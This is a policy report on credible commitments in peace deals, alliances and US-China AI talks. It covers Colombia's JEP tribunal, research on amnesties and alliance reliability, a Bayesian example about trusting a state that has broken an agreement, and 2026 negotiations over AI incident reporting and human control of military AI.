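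Part of the criticism was that the ruling against the FARC leaders mentioned an "authorized perimeter" without saying where it was, although the peace agreement had set a maximum size for it. In July 2026 the tribunal's appeal judges upheld the eight-year sentences. But they cancelled 36 provisions of the first ruling and added 35 projects that victims had proposed, according to KienyKe's *Más de 21.000 secuestros*. The leaders must now work from eight to five on weekdays and stay in assigned municipalities, and they could go to an ordinary prison if they break the terms, according to Las2Orillas' *El veterano magistrado Eduardo Cifuentes leyó la sentencia definitiva contra la cúpula* (2026). They accepted the judgment, said they would review it with their lawyers, and called it proof that the system worked, according to Radio Santa Fe's *Excabecillas de las exFarc afirman que acatan sentencia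 de la JEP* (2026).

The political threat to the tribunal is more serious. President Abelardo de la Espriella, who took office in August 2026, had accused it of washing the hands of terrorists. In October a Senate committee approved a constitutional amendment to close it in March 2028. The 2027 budget also cut the tribunal's funding by 100 billion pesos, according to El Espectador's *Proyecto que busca la terminación de la JEP en 2028*.

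The JEP replied that closing it would leave about 10,000 lower-ranking people without a decision on their legal status and might renew scrutiny by the International Criminal Court, according to Infobae's *La JEP cuestionó el proyecto que busca acabar con el tribunal* (2026). The amendment's sponsor, Senator Enrique Gómez, said that ordinary courts would take over the cases and that people would keep the legal benefits they had already received, according to Infobae's *En el Congreso comenzó el debate para eliminar la JEP* (2026). The amendment failed on 18 November because opposition senators walked out, leaving the chamber without a quorum. Gómez plans to reintroduce it in 2027, according to El Espectador's *Se hundió en Senado el proyecto para limitar la JEP en 2028*.

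Anyone who trades a confession for a lighter sentence faces a commitment problem. The former commanders cannot take back their public confessions, but a later government can try to change what they received in return. Rebels now deciding whether to negotiate with Colombia will notice that risk. A tribunal that can finish most of its cases before the next election or two would make a safer offer, so the JEP's slowness has made its offer less credible as well as harming the victims.

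### Which amnesties go with lasting peace?

Negotiators often assume that amnesties help end wars. Dancy (2018), in *Deals with the Devil*, tested this with data on amnesties that governments enacted during or after civil wars since 1946. He compared conflicts with and without an amnesty, matching them on features such as intensity and whether the dispute was over territory. He examined whether the fighting ended and, if it did, whether it resumed.

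Of the 297 amnesties aimed at ending a civil war in Dancy's *The Impact of Amnesties on Violence and Peace*, 77 (26%) protected people who had committed serious human rights violations. Mallinder (2018) found a similar share, 22%, in a separate dataset. About 60% of Dancy's amnesties came while fighting was still going on. Amnesties offered during the fighting did not make a war more likely to end, and wars with them tended to last longer. Dancy thinks rebels see such offers as a trick or a sign of weakness.

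Amnesties enacted after the fighting stopped were associated with a lower risk of renewed war, especially when they were part of a peace agreement. But Dancy found no such benefit from amnesties that covered atrocities. He argues that such amnesties show future rebels that extreme violence goes unpunished.

The table uses estimates from a supplementary check in which Dancy did not match the cases. The check covers 389 periods of peace, 148 of which ended in renewed fighting. The percentages are calculated from his coefficients and compare each kind of amnesty with no amnesty.

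| Amnesty after the fighting | Risk of renewed war | Statistical significance |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded serious violations | 53% lower | 1% level |
| Covered serious violations | 47% lower | 10% level only |
| Part of a peace agreement | 65% lower | 1% level |
| Outside a peace agreement | 38% lower | Not significant |

The first two estimates are close, though the second is less certain, and this check doesn't show that covering atrocities cancels an amnesty's benefit. His coding may also blur the difference, because he counted an amnesty as covering serious violations if its wording was vague enough to let perpetrators escape trial. Nepal's 2006 arrangements fell into this group, although the peace agreement also promised to investigate abuses. The evidence that including an amnesty helps a peace agreement last looks stronger than the evidence that pardoning atrocities makes it fail. But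 the amnesty may not be the cause, since enemies who can agree on one may have been more likely to keep the peace anyway.

### The victims' case against amnesty

Victims' objections do not depend on these statistics. A politician who pardons a killer gives up a claim that belongs largely to the victim's family, and may get a place in government in exchange. The Biko family made a version of this argument in their lawsuit. Supporters of amnesty answer that continued war would create new victims, who have no representative at the talks, and that most perpetrators would never face a court even without an amnesty.

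That answer is persuasive when a particular commander can restart the war and will not sign without immunity. Dancy's results give little reason to assume that every commander is in that position. About three quarters of the amnesties he counted did not cover atrocities, so governments have often offered rebels less than full immunity. Colombia's FARC leaders disarmed without immunity for their worst crimes, and in 2026 they accepted their sentences even as the new president's allies were trying to close the court that had imposed them.

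## How much does a broken promise say about the next one?

If Colombia's Congress closes the tribunal, rebels who later negotiate with the state will have to decide how much to hold the closure against it. They might blame only the politicians who voted for it, distrust every Colombian government, or distrust only the state's promises about courts. The best data on such questions come from military alliances, because scholars have recorded which states kept and which broke them from 1816 onward.

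### Promises and threats

A state can have a reputation for *resolve*, meaning its willingness to risk war to get what it wants, and a separate reputation for keeping agreements. Belland might carry out every threat it makes and still ignore half its treaties.

The best-known sceptics about reputation mainly dispute reputations for resolve. Jonathan Mercer's *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), a study of crises before the First World War, argues that governments attribute conduct they dislike to the other side's character and conduct they welcome to its circumstances. When an enemy backs down, they think it had no choice, so it does not acquire a reputation for weakness. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press studied crises in the 1930s and the Cold War. He found that leaders judged an enemy's threats by its current power and interests, and paid little attention to whether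 it had backed down before.

Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, distinguish their subject from Mercer's because they ask how likely a state is to honour its treaties. The word "reputation" often obscures this difference. Joseph and McManus (2022), in *Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, for instance, use "international reputation" as shorthand for a reputation for resolve, so a hasty reader could mistake a finding about threats for one about promises. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, a reply to a sceptic, argues that focusing narrowly on coercive threats misses other settings, including alliances, where researchers have found that reputation matters.

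Alliances involve reputations for both resolve and keeping agreements, because a promise to defend an ally is also a promise to fight. Most AI agreements would depend more on a reputation for keeping agreements, because they would require a party to report accidents, admit inspectors or hold back a model. Resolve would matter mainly when one party threatened to punish a breach.

### When do allies break their promises?

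*Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Leeds, 2003) found that when wars between 1816 and 1944 tested alliance commitments, states fulfilled them about 75% of the time. Major powers and non-democracies were more likely to break their commitments, according to the summary in *Previous commitments & future promises* (Kimball and Alatassi, 2009). Leeds argued that such states lose less by breaking a promise, partly because they are harder to punish. Violations were also more likely when a state's power or its way of making policy had changed since it signed.

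Two later studies measured the effect of such changes on opportunistic abrogation, which means a member abandoning an alliance in breach of its terms. Leeds and Savun (2007) studied two-member alliances formed between 1816 and 1989, and Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2008) studied those between 1919 and 2001. The table gives their results as Kimball and Alatassi report them.

| Change after signing | Rate of opportunistic abrogation | Study |
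|---|---|---|
| A member's military power changes | 152% higher | Leeds and Savun |
| A member allies with an outside state | 128% higher | Leeds and Savun |
| A member's political institutions change | 77% higher | Leeds and Savun |
| A non-democracy gets a leader with a different base of support | Nearly four times as high | Leeds, Mattes and Vogel |
| A democracy gets such a leader | No observable effect | Leeds, Mattes and Vogel |

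If two alliances in 100 normally end this way in a year, a 152% increase would raise that to about five in 100. Most alliances would therefore survive the year even after a large shift in power.

None of the predictors in the table is a past breach, so a government that looked only at its partner's record would miss them all and might go on trusting a state whose reasons for keeping the agreement had disappeared. An AI developer that promised restraint while it trailed its rivals could also reconsider the promise once it was ahead, though nobody has tested whether the alliance results apply to companies.

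### Do violators pay for it?

Whether states hold past breaches against each other is a separate question. In *The Costs of Reneging*, Gibler (2008) followed pairs of states and recorded each breach under the leader who committed it for as long as that leader stayed in office. Leaders who had violated an alliance were less likely to form new ones. Leaders' alliance records also affected their involvement in international disputes.

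In *Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation*, Crescenzi, Kathman and colleagues (2012) scored states on their alliance histories between 1816 and 2000, giving violations less weight as time passed. A reputation for upholding agreements significantly improved a state's chance of joining later alliances.

Kimball and Alatassi doubted that violators suffer much. They took 60 states whose alliances had ended before 1950 and checked which formed alliances afterwards. Of the 18 states responsible for a violation, 17 (94%) allied again, compared with 31 (74%) of the 42 that were not.

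These numbers are striking but compatible with Gibler's finding that violators were less likely to form alliances, since most violators could still have formed one eventually. Many of the leaders who broke alliances in the 1930s were also gone by 1950, so on his account their successors would have started afresh. And allies were unusually easy to find in the years after 1949, because the United States and the Soviet Union were both recruiting.

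*How International Reputation Matters* (LeVeck and Narang, 2017) offers a reason why some violators recover easily. A breach is informative only if reliable states would have been less likely than unreliable ones to commit it. It therefore reveals little about a state in "harder times", when many states are breaking their alliances, and more in "easier times", when most are keeping theirs.

LeVeck and Narang therefore gave each state an unreliability score that counts a violation more heavily when few other states in its region were committing them. In their appendix, Malta has a score of 81 with a single violation, from 1987, while Egypt had committed five by 1976 and scored only 63. Six communist states in eastern Europe each score 9, with one violation from 1949, the year the Soviet bloc renounced its treaties with Yugoslavia.

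In data covering 4,794 state-years, a higher score was associated with a lower chance of gaining an alliance, and the result was significant at the 1% level. A plain count of violations was a much weaker predictor, significant only at the 10% level in the simplest model and not significant once the model accounted for the time since a state's last new alliance.

The size of the effect is less certain, because LeVeck and Narang rounded the published coefficient, which is about −0.01 per point. At that value, the 75-point gap between Malta and Mali, which scored 6 for one violation in 1960, would roughly halve the odds of a new alliance, but the true reduction could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds. The penalty also seems to fade, since a state's chance of a new alliance drops right after a violation and then climbs for about 15 years.

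The regional rate is a rough guide to how hard a promise was to keep. If every government in a region is untrustworthy, they will all break their alliances and each will get a lenient score.

Violators may also face consequences that don't show up in the number of alliances they form. *International reputation and alliance portfolios*, by Narang and LeVeck, found that unreliable states were more likely to end up in alliances with several members, where one defection does less damage. States that relied on an unreliable partner in a two-member alliance tended to sign more alliances as insurance. Narang and LeVeck also cite Mattes's *Reputation, Symmetry, and Alliance Design* (2012), which found that past violators get treaties with more precise terms and other safeguards.

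However, all these studies measure how other states treat a violator, not whether it breaks its next promise. Governments that avoid violators evidently believe past breaches predict future ones, and they have strong reasons to get this right, but their belief is indirect evidence. The studies by Leeds and her co-authors come closer to predicting breaches, and they suggest that changed circumstances make breaches more likely.

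### The leader, the state or the subject

Gibler attributed a record of keeping or breaking agreements to the leader, and Crescenzi and colleagues attributed it to the state. That choice affects whether a government should respond to a breach by waiting for a new leader, demanding safeguards from whoever is in charge, or avoiding one kind of agreement.

McGillivray and Smith's *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments* (2000) uses a mathematical model to show why it can make sense to hold a breach against the leader alone. Two leaders repeatedly choose to cooperate or cheat. Each country gets 3 points if both cooperate and 2 if both cheat. If only one cheats, that leader's country gets 4 and the other gets 1. Let *d* be the value today of one point received in the next round, so a patient player has a *d* close to 1.

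Suppose first that cheating once ends cooperation between the countries for ever. A leader who cooperates can expect 3 points in every round, while one who cheats gets 4 now and 2 in every later round. Cooperating is worthwhile only if

3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*),

which means that *d* must be at least 0.5.

Now suppose that cooperation resumes as soon as the cheating leader leaves office. His citizens then have a reason to remove him, so he risks losing office if he cheats. If holding office is worth *v* points a round to him, he will cooperate when *d* is at least 1/(1 + *v*), which is 0.25 when *v* = 3. A leader with *d* = 0.4 would therefore cooperate under this threat, but not under the threat against the whole country.

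It works only if the citizens would remove him. In this example, restoring cooperation gains them one point a round, starting in the next round, so they will give up at most *d*/(1 − *d*) points to remove him, or about 0.67 when *d* is 0.4. An election might require less than that, but a revolution would require far more, and a dictator who expects to stay in power risks no more than the rest of his country does. McGillivray and Smith conclude that leaders are more trustworthy partners when their citizens can easily replace them.

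They give the example of Jordan, whose Gulf neighbours cut economic ties after King Hussein refused to enforce sanctions on Iraq. When he died in February 1999, the Gulf states quickly offered help to his son Abdullah, although few of Jordan's policies had changed. This fits the theory, but the neighbours may also have feared what would happen if an untested king ran out of money.

McGillivray and Smith's later book, *Punishing the Prince* (2008), describes tests in which volunteers played the game in teams. Each team had a leader who chose on its behalf, and a change of leader gave the teams a chance to start cooperating again. The book also reports patterns in trade and government debt that are consistent with the theory.

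The model assumes that one leader is solely responsible for policy, which McGillivray and Smith admit is often unrealistic. If Belland's president ordered the security chief to stop the accident reports because they were embarrassing, dismissing the chief would leave the cause in place. A change of leader also makes a good record less reliable as evidence. If Leeds, Mattes and Vogel are right, a non-democracy that has kept its alliances for twenty years becomes more likely to break them when someone with different supporters takes over.

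Downs and Jones treat the subject of an agreement as more important than who signed it. They argue that states have several reputations. In their view, a breach should lower trust in another agreement only if the same kinds of shock make both agreements more burdensome to keep, and the violator values the other agreement no more than the one it broke.

Belland's breach over accident reports meets the condition about shocks for Arvia's proposed inspections, because having something to hide at its computing centres would make both the reports and the inspections more awkward for Belland. The breach is no reason to expect Belland to cheat on a fisheries treaty. It is also weaker evidence about the inspections if Belland cared little about the reports but badly wants the inspections. A breach is stronger evidence in the opposite case, because a state that breaks an agreement it values highly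 will probably also break a similar one that it values less.

Downs and Jones illustrate this with the United States, which had paid its NATO bills while falling behind on its United Nations dues. Officials at each organisation judged the United States by how it behaved towards their own organisation. The United States and China both have long records on many subjects, so a single grade for either would hide such differences.

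States do sometimes respond to a breach in one area by acting in an unrelated one, for example by restricting trade over a weapons violation. Downs and Jones count this as coercion, because the states imposing the penalty want to change the violator's behaviour and need not expect it to cheat on trade. If the violator had lost its reputation, they would protect themselves where its next breach could hurt them most.

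The main weakness of their theory is that it rests on argument and examples, and they concede that little is known about which agreements become burdensome at the same time. *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* also claims that the damage can spread further when the broken promise concerned security. Rivals may conclude that the violator lacks restraint and respond by arming, forming hostile alliances or refusing informal cooperation. Breaking an AI agreement with military importance could provoke the same reaction.

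LeVeck and Narang also calculated a score for individual leaders, which predicted fewer new alliances, much as the state score did. But they did not put both scores in the same model, so the results don't show whether other governments pay attention to the leader or the state.

A more practical approach is to ask what caused the breach and whether the cause is still there. Replacing the American negotiators would not have solved the problem when Congress refused to abolish the American Selling Price. If a leader lied for his own benefit, much of the risk ends when he leaves office. If a recession made a trade promise too expensive to keep, the main risk is the next recession, whoever is in office.

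The same reasoning applies to companies, which McGillivray and Smith say their theory also covers. A chief executive whom the board can dismiss resembles an elected leader, while one who controls most of the shareholder votes resembles an autocrat. If a government refuses to deal with a company until that second kind of chief executive leaves, it may wait a long time.

### A worked example

Suppose Arvia's analysts want to know how far to trust Belland. They sort countries into reliable ones, which break one promise in ten, and unreliable ones, which break five in ten. Before looking at Belland's record, they give it a 0.6 chance of being reliable.

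Imagine 100 countries like Belland, 60 of them reliable and 40 unreliable. If each makes one promise, six of the reliable countries and 20 of the unreliable ones will break it. Only six of the 26 violators are reliable, so a single breach lowers the chance that Belland is reliable to 6/26, or about 0.23.

Now suppose Belland has also kept three other promises. A reliable country keeps all three with probability 0.9³, or 0.729, and an unreliable one with probability 0.5³, or 0.125. That leaves about 4.4 of the six reliable violators and 2.5 of the 20 unreliable ones. The chance that Belland is reliable is now about 0.64, slightly higher than at the start.

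The breach might instead have come during a crisis in which seven in ten reliable countries and nine in ten unreliable ones would have broken their word. Then 42 reliable and 36 unreliable countries would have broken theirs, and that breach alone would leave the chance that Belland is reliable at about 0.54. This calculation illustrates LeVeck and Narang's point about harder times.

The table also shows the chance that Belland breaks its next promise, if that promise is an ordinary one.

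| What Arvia knows about Belland | Chance it is reliable | Chance it breaks the next promise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| One breach | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| One breach and three kept promises | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| One breach in a crisis | 0.54 | 0.28 |

One ordinary breach makes Belland look much less reliable, but it is still more likely than not to keep its next promise, because even unreliable countries keep half of theirs. Whether a 41% risk of another breach is acceptable depends on what Arvia would lose. That risk might be tolerable if the breach would be a late accident report, but far too high if it would be a secret training run that could not be undone.

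These results depend on the invented rates, and nobody has good estimates of the real rates for governments or AI companies. They also depend on the assumptions that Belland stays the same type of country throughout and that its promises are *independent*, meaning that if we already knew Belland's type, learning whether it kept one promise wouldn't help us predict whether it would keep the next.

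This assumption is often false for real promises. If the three kept promises were quarterly reports that the same office filed under the same treaty, they might provide little more evidence than one report. Counting them as one would lower the estimated chance that Belland is reliable from 0.64 to about 0.35. Similarly, several breaches with a single cause, such as a change of government, should get less weight than the same number of unrelated breaches.

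### Building a record on cheap promises

A party can also improve its record by making promises that are very easy to keep. Suppose reliable countries would keep such a promise 99 times in 100 and unreliable ones 97 times. Keeping three of them should raise Arvia's estimate only from 0.60 to 0.61, but analysts who mistook them for ordinary promises would raise it to 0.90. About 29 easy promises kept would provide as much evidence as one ordinary promise kept.

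Some parties might do this deliberately. Downs and Jones describe a model by the economist Joel Sobel in which a player can build a good reputation while little is at stake and then exploit it when the stakes are high. They add that states often test a new partner on modest agreements before risking important ones. These tests are sensible, but a partner who expects them has good reason to comply, whatever it plans to do later.

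A good record can also come from caution. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds found in *Careful Commitments* that alliances among democracies were more likely than others to require only consultation in a crisis, rather than active help. They argue that democratic leaders foresee the consequences of breaking a promise and so prefer limited promises they expect to keep. A state that promises only what it can deliver is an honest and good partner, but its record is weaker evidence of how it would handle a harder promise.

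A frontier AI developer might publish every promised safety report for five years before it first has to choose between a promise and a profitable product. The reports would show that it can meet deadlines. They would be much weaker evidence of how it would choose than one earlier case in which it kept a promise that required a real sacrifice, as President Carter did with his Bonn summit promise on oil prices.

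## Who can speak for the United States and for China on AI?

Diplomats led the first talks on AI between the American and Chinese governments, in 2024. When talks resumed in 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice premier who handles trade, He Lifeng, had taken over. Both men have their presidents' backing, but neither runs the agencies that test AI models or the armed forces that use them.

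### Geneva, 2024

Fudan University researchers trace the US-China talks on AI to a summit between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in San Francisco in November 2023. Delegations from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one, according to Asia Society's July 2026 analysis, *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

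In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel then lapsed. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the State Department envoy's post disappeared, and the two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026.

Asia Society says the channel ended mainly because it was staffed by generalists rather than by institutions with technical knowledge and authority over the most capable models. This is only partly convincing, because a new administration could have replaced technical officials too, and within six months of Geneva the two presidents had reached what Asia Society itself called the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. But that understanding concerned weapons that both presidents command, so no company had to do anything. Diplomats would have found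 it much harder to deliver a promise about how OpenAI or DeepSeek tests its models.

### From Beijing to New York

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers aircraft, beef and two new boards for trade and investment, but not AI. Four days after the summit ended, China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

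Bessent ranked the coming talks on "AI protocols" among the three most important achievements of the visit and said they aimed to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to the newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. He expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they took about 18 weeks to start.

Bessent and He met in New York on the weekend of 19 and 20 September. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Sedensky's Associated Press report, *Bessent* (2026). The negotiators kept American export controls on AI chips out of the talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue held "under the China-US economic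 and trade consultation mechanism" (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Beijing had thus accepted AI as part of the trade talks, although its foreign ministry had announced the dialogue in May.

Trump and Xi endorsed the plan in Washington a few days later. Both governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China kept the word "AI" in its text and said it respected the American wording.

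The missing details matter more than the difference in names. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which kinds of incident were covered or what a notification would contain. The two militaries also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). If an AI system on a warship malfunctioned near Taiwan, officials might not know which channel to use.

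The channel was still not working in mid-November. Sources told Reuters that the two sides had relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

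### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". The Straits Times reported his remarks in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

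No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) does quote a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". These remarks make it likely that the presidents discussed human control, but they are weaker evidence that Xi accepted Bessent's rule for military decisions.

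Bessent's wording also leaves the scope of the rule unclear. If an AI system chooses a target for one small drone and fires without asking anyone, the strike breaks a rule that covers any military decision, but may not break one that covers only major actions. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves each strike, or that she sets the system's limits beforehand and leaves it running. Without a text, each government can adopt the reading that suits it, and neither can easily show that the other has cheated.

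Unlike Bessent, Trump and Xi command their countries' armed forces, so they have the control that such a promise requires. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced in September that he would set up an Autonomous Warfare Command, and his department would have to turn the understanding into orders. In China, the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, would do this.

Trade negotiators have moved faster on farm products than the AI negotiators have on AI. Trump and Xi created the Board of Trade in May, and *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (News, 2026) reports that its agriculture working group first met on 23 and 24 November. This shows that the two governments can name people and fix a meeting when they agree on the subject, although trade officials had the advantage of having argued about beef and soybeans for decades. Trump and Xi expect to meet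 again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### The expertise-authority gap

Asia Society argues that besides mistrust, an AI agreement faces a second obstacle, which it calls the "expertise-authority gap". In both the United States and China, the people who know most about testing advanced models often lack the authority to act on what they find, while the officials with authority often lack the knowledge to judge the tests.

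Suppose government scientists find that a new model can take over parts of an electricity grid. They can write a report, but they may be unable to delay the model's release or reach the president. An official who sees the president every day could ask for a delay, but might not know whether the test was sound or whether a small change to the model would fix the problem. An agreement needs both kinds of people, and each country has to know whom to contact in the other.

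Asia Society divides the work into five functions and finds that no single body in either country performs them all. The table lists the main bodies Asia Society describes, grouped by function. It also includes Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, whom Trump put in charge of AI in October.

| Function | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI); National Nuclear Security Administration for nuclear risks | Shanghai AI Laboratory and some other members of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) |
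| National security | National Security Agency; Office of the National Cyber Director; Clayton | Ministry of State Security; Ministry of Public Security; People's Liberation Army |
| Industrial policy | Commerce Department; White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | National Development and Reform Commission; Ministry of Industry and Information Technology |
| Diplomacy | Treasury, which leads the talks; State Department | He Lifeng, who leads the talks; ministries of commerce and foreign affairs |
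| Access to the leader | Bessent; Clayton | Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff; Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang |

Bessent appears in two rows because of his department and his closeness to Trump. He Lifeng oversees finance and trade and has allies in the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, but other leaders are responsible for much of AI policy. Ding Xuexiang oversees science and technology policy. Cai Qi, whom an American negotiator may never meet, sits on the party commissions for national security and cyberspace, so reports on dangerous models are likely to reach Xi through him.

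The five functions do not include the power to stop a model's release, which an agreement on dangerous models would need. The Cyberspace Administration of China has much of that power because developers must register generative AI services with it and pass a security assessment, though its main concern is controlling online information. The United States has no equivalent regulator. An executive order of June 2026 encourages companies to give the government up to 30 days of access before they release certain models, but they can refuse. The government came closest to a veto when the Commerce Department used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5.

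This difference affects what each government could promise. Chinese negotiators could offer to hold back a model if they persuaded the Cyberspace Administration to act. American negotiators would need the developer's consent, a new law or an inventive use of an existing one to make the same offer.

### What Clayton's appointment changed

In July, the White House had no AI "czar", the president's chief adviser on AI. David Sacks, a technology investor, had left the job in March. Asia Society hoped Trump would choose a successor who could deal with both industry and government and bring agencies together for the talks with China.

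Trump chose Clayton on 4 October to lead a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton is a corporate lawyer who has chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission and run the federal prosecutor's office in Manhattan. He has no background in the technology industry, according to The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar* (2026). But he has access to the president, authority over much of the intelligence community and long experience enforcing rules on companies.

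Jay Clayton's appointment has partly closed the gap on the American side. The task force is looking for ways to make AI companies behave responsibly under existing law, according to *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026). But the job Trump announced was to coordinate the government's dealings with companies, consumers and other groups at home, and to keep the United States ahead. Trump did not mention talks with China. The other members he named run the Federal Trade Commission, the government's personnel office and the Pentagon's research arm, according to *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (KUNR, 2026). None came from the Treasury, the State Department or CAISI.

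Clayton therefore deals with the companies while Bessent deals with Beijing. If Bessent promised to report every serious incident within a day, he would depend on Clayton's task force, or another body, to make the companies report to Washington in time. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, the task force has 120 days to produce a report on AI's risks and the federal government's role. Counted from the announcement, the report is due at the start of February 2027, and it would be a good place to settle who does what.

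Clayton could also become a counterpart himself. At his confirmation hearing in July, he said that the United States could work with Beijing economically, according to *Trump intel pick to play ‘helpful’ role in agreeing economic strategy* (Quaggin, 2026). But he runs the agencies that spy on China. Asia Society doubted that the National Security Agency belonged in the early rounds because it is an intelligence organisation, and the same doubt applies to him.

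### An agency and a network

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, and until 2025 it was called the US AI Safety Institute. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let it test advanced models. These agreements are voluntary, and CAISI can recommend changes but cannot order them. In June 2026 administration officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its test results while they carried out the new executive order.

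Despite its similar name, CnAISDA is a different kind of body from its American counterpart. Its founders unveiled it in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit, as a network of existing institutions. Members include Tsinghua University's institute for AI governance, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and two research bodies with ties to the industry ministry. Prominent scientists support it, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao. Several members test models, but the network itself does not, and it cannot negotiate for the government.

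CAISI's director can at least speak for CAISI. If he wants to compare tests with China, he has to choose among CnAISDA's members, and none of them can bind the others. One member, the Beijing Academy, is also an awkward choice because the United States put it on a trade blacklist in 2025.

Access to models is another difficulty. Chinese researchers argue that they cannot judge a system's safety without access to it, but officials in Washington can easily take that as a request for sensitive American technology. Chinese officials may see CAISI's work with American companies as proof that those companies serve the national-security state.

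CAISI and the Shanghai laboratory could begin by each testing the same model, one that anyone can download, for its ability to break into computers. If CAISI found that the model completed 30% of the tasks and Shanghai found 45%, they would learn that their methods differ and could find out why without showing each other anything secret. Each would need to understand that difference before it could interpret the other's warning about a private model.

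They could also start from China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which the country's national cybersecurity standards committee and computer emergency centre revised in September 2025. The new version includes a system for grading risks and covers cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and the misuse of models to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Asia Society thinks preventing the misuse of AI to make such weapons may be the easiest place to begin, since neither government wants other groups to acquire them. It warns that American officials will find cyberattacks harder to discuss after Chinese intrusions into US infrastructure.

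### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the new head of CAISI at the Commerce Department was Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher with first-hand knowledge of advanced models. The White House forced him out four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic, according to Asia Society, which cites the Washington Post. Anthropic was in dispute with the Pentagon and with Sacks, who remained influential after leaving his White House post. The Commerce Department replaced Burns with Chris Fall, a former director of the Energy Department's Office of Science.

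The decision was bad, though the concern behind it was reasonable. The head of CAISI has to judge models from Anthropic and its competitors, and a competitor might doubt that a former Anthropic employee would be fair. The usual remedy is to keep the official out of decisions about his old employer. Asia Society gives no sign that Burns had done anything wrong, and its account suggests that the reason was the quarrel with Anthropic rather than a worry about fairness.

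Opponents in a negotiation often reject each other's delegates, as Israel did before Madrid, but Burns was rejected by his own government. His removal matters beyond one appointment because few people have worked closely with the most capable models, and most of them learned to do so at a handful of companies. If the White House excludes people from any company it is fighting, it will have fewer experts to send, and those who remain may wonder whether their own former employer will be next. Beijing also has reason to ask how long an American technical counterpart will keep the job.

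Fall had run a large scientific office and understood government, so his appointment was not a disaster. He may have more influence than Burns would have had. The problem is that the White House judged a candidate by his previous employer rather than on his own merits.

### What unofficial talks can do

Scientists have kept meeting while their governments were not talking. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) brought Chinese and Western researchers together at Ditchley Park in England in 2023 and in Beijing and Venice in 2024. Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua, signed statements there on "red lines", things that AI systems should never do. Diplomats call such meetings *Track 2* and talks between governments *Track 1*.

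People in Track 2 talks can explore an idea without committing anyone to it. A Chinese scientist can suggest a definition of "loss of control", hear why an American thinks it is too broad, and revise it. An official who did the same might have to explain a concession to his minister. Scientists can also meet year after year, so they may know each other much better than officials who change jobs after an election.

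Experts can also warn governments, before drafting begins, about terms the other side would reject. aisafetychina collected the views of Chinese experts around the May summit. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic and proposed narrower work, such as exercises on AI accidents and shared terms for risks. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University said China would not accept being brought "passively" under rules the United States had written alone. Neither expert speaks for the Chinese government.

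Nobody at an IDAIS meeting can promise that a company will stop a training run or that an army will keep a human in charge of its missiles. The participants do not see classified tests, and they cannot check whether a government has adopted a red line that its scientists endorsed. Scientists who attend may also be more worried about AI than the officials who make decisions, so their agreement can make the governments seem closer than they are.

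The Oslo talks succeeded partly because Israel sent officials once the academics had made progress. IDAIS will have a similar effect only if somebody with a mandate takes up its work. American officials, including those at CAISI, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers so far, according to Asia Society.

### Should Bessent and He keep the lead?

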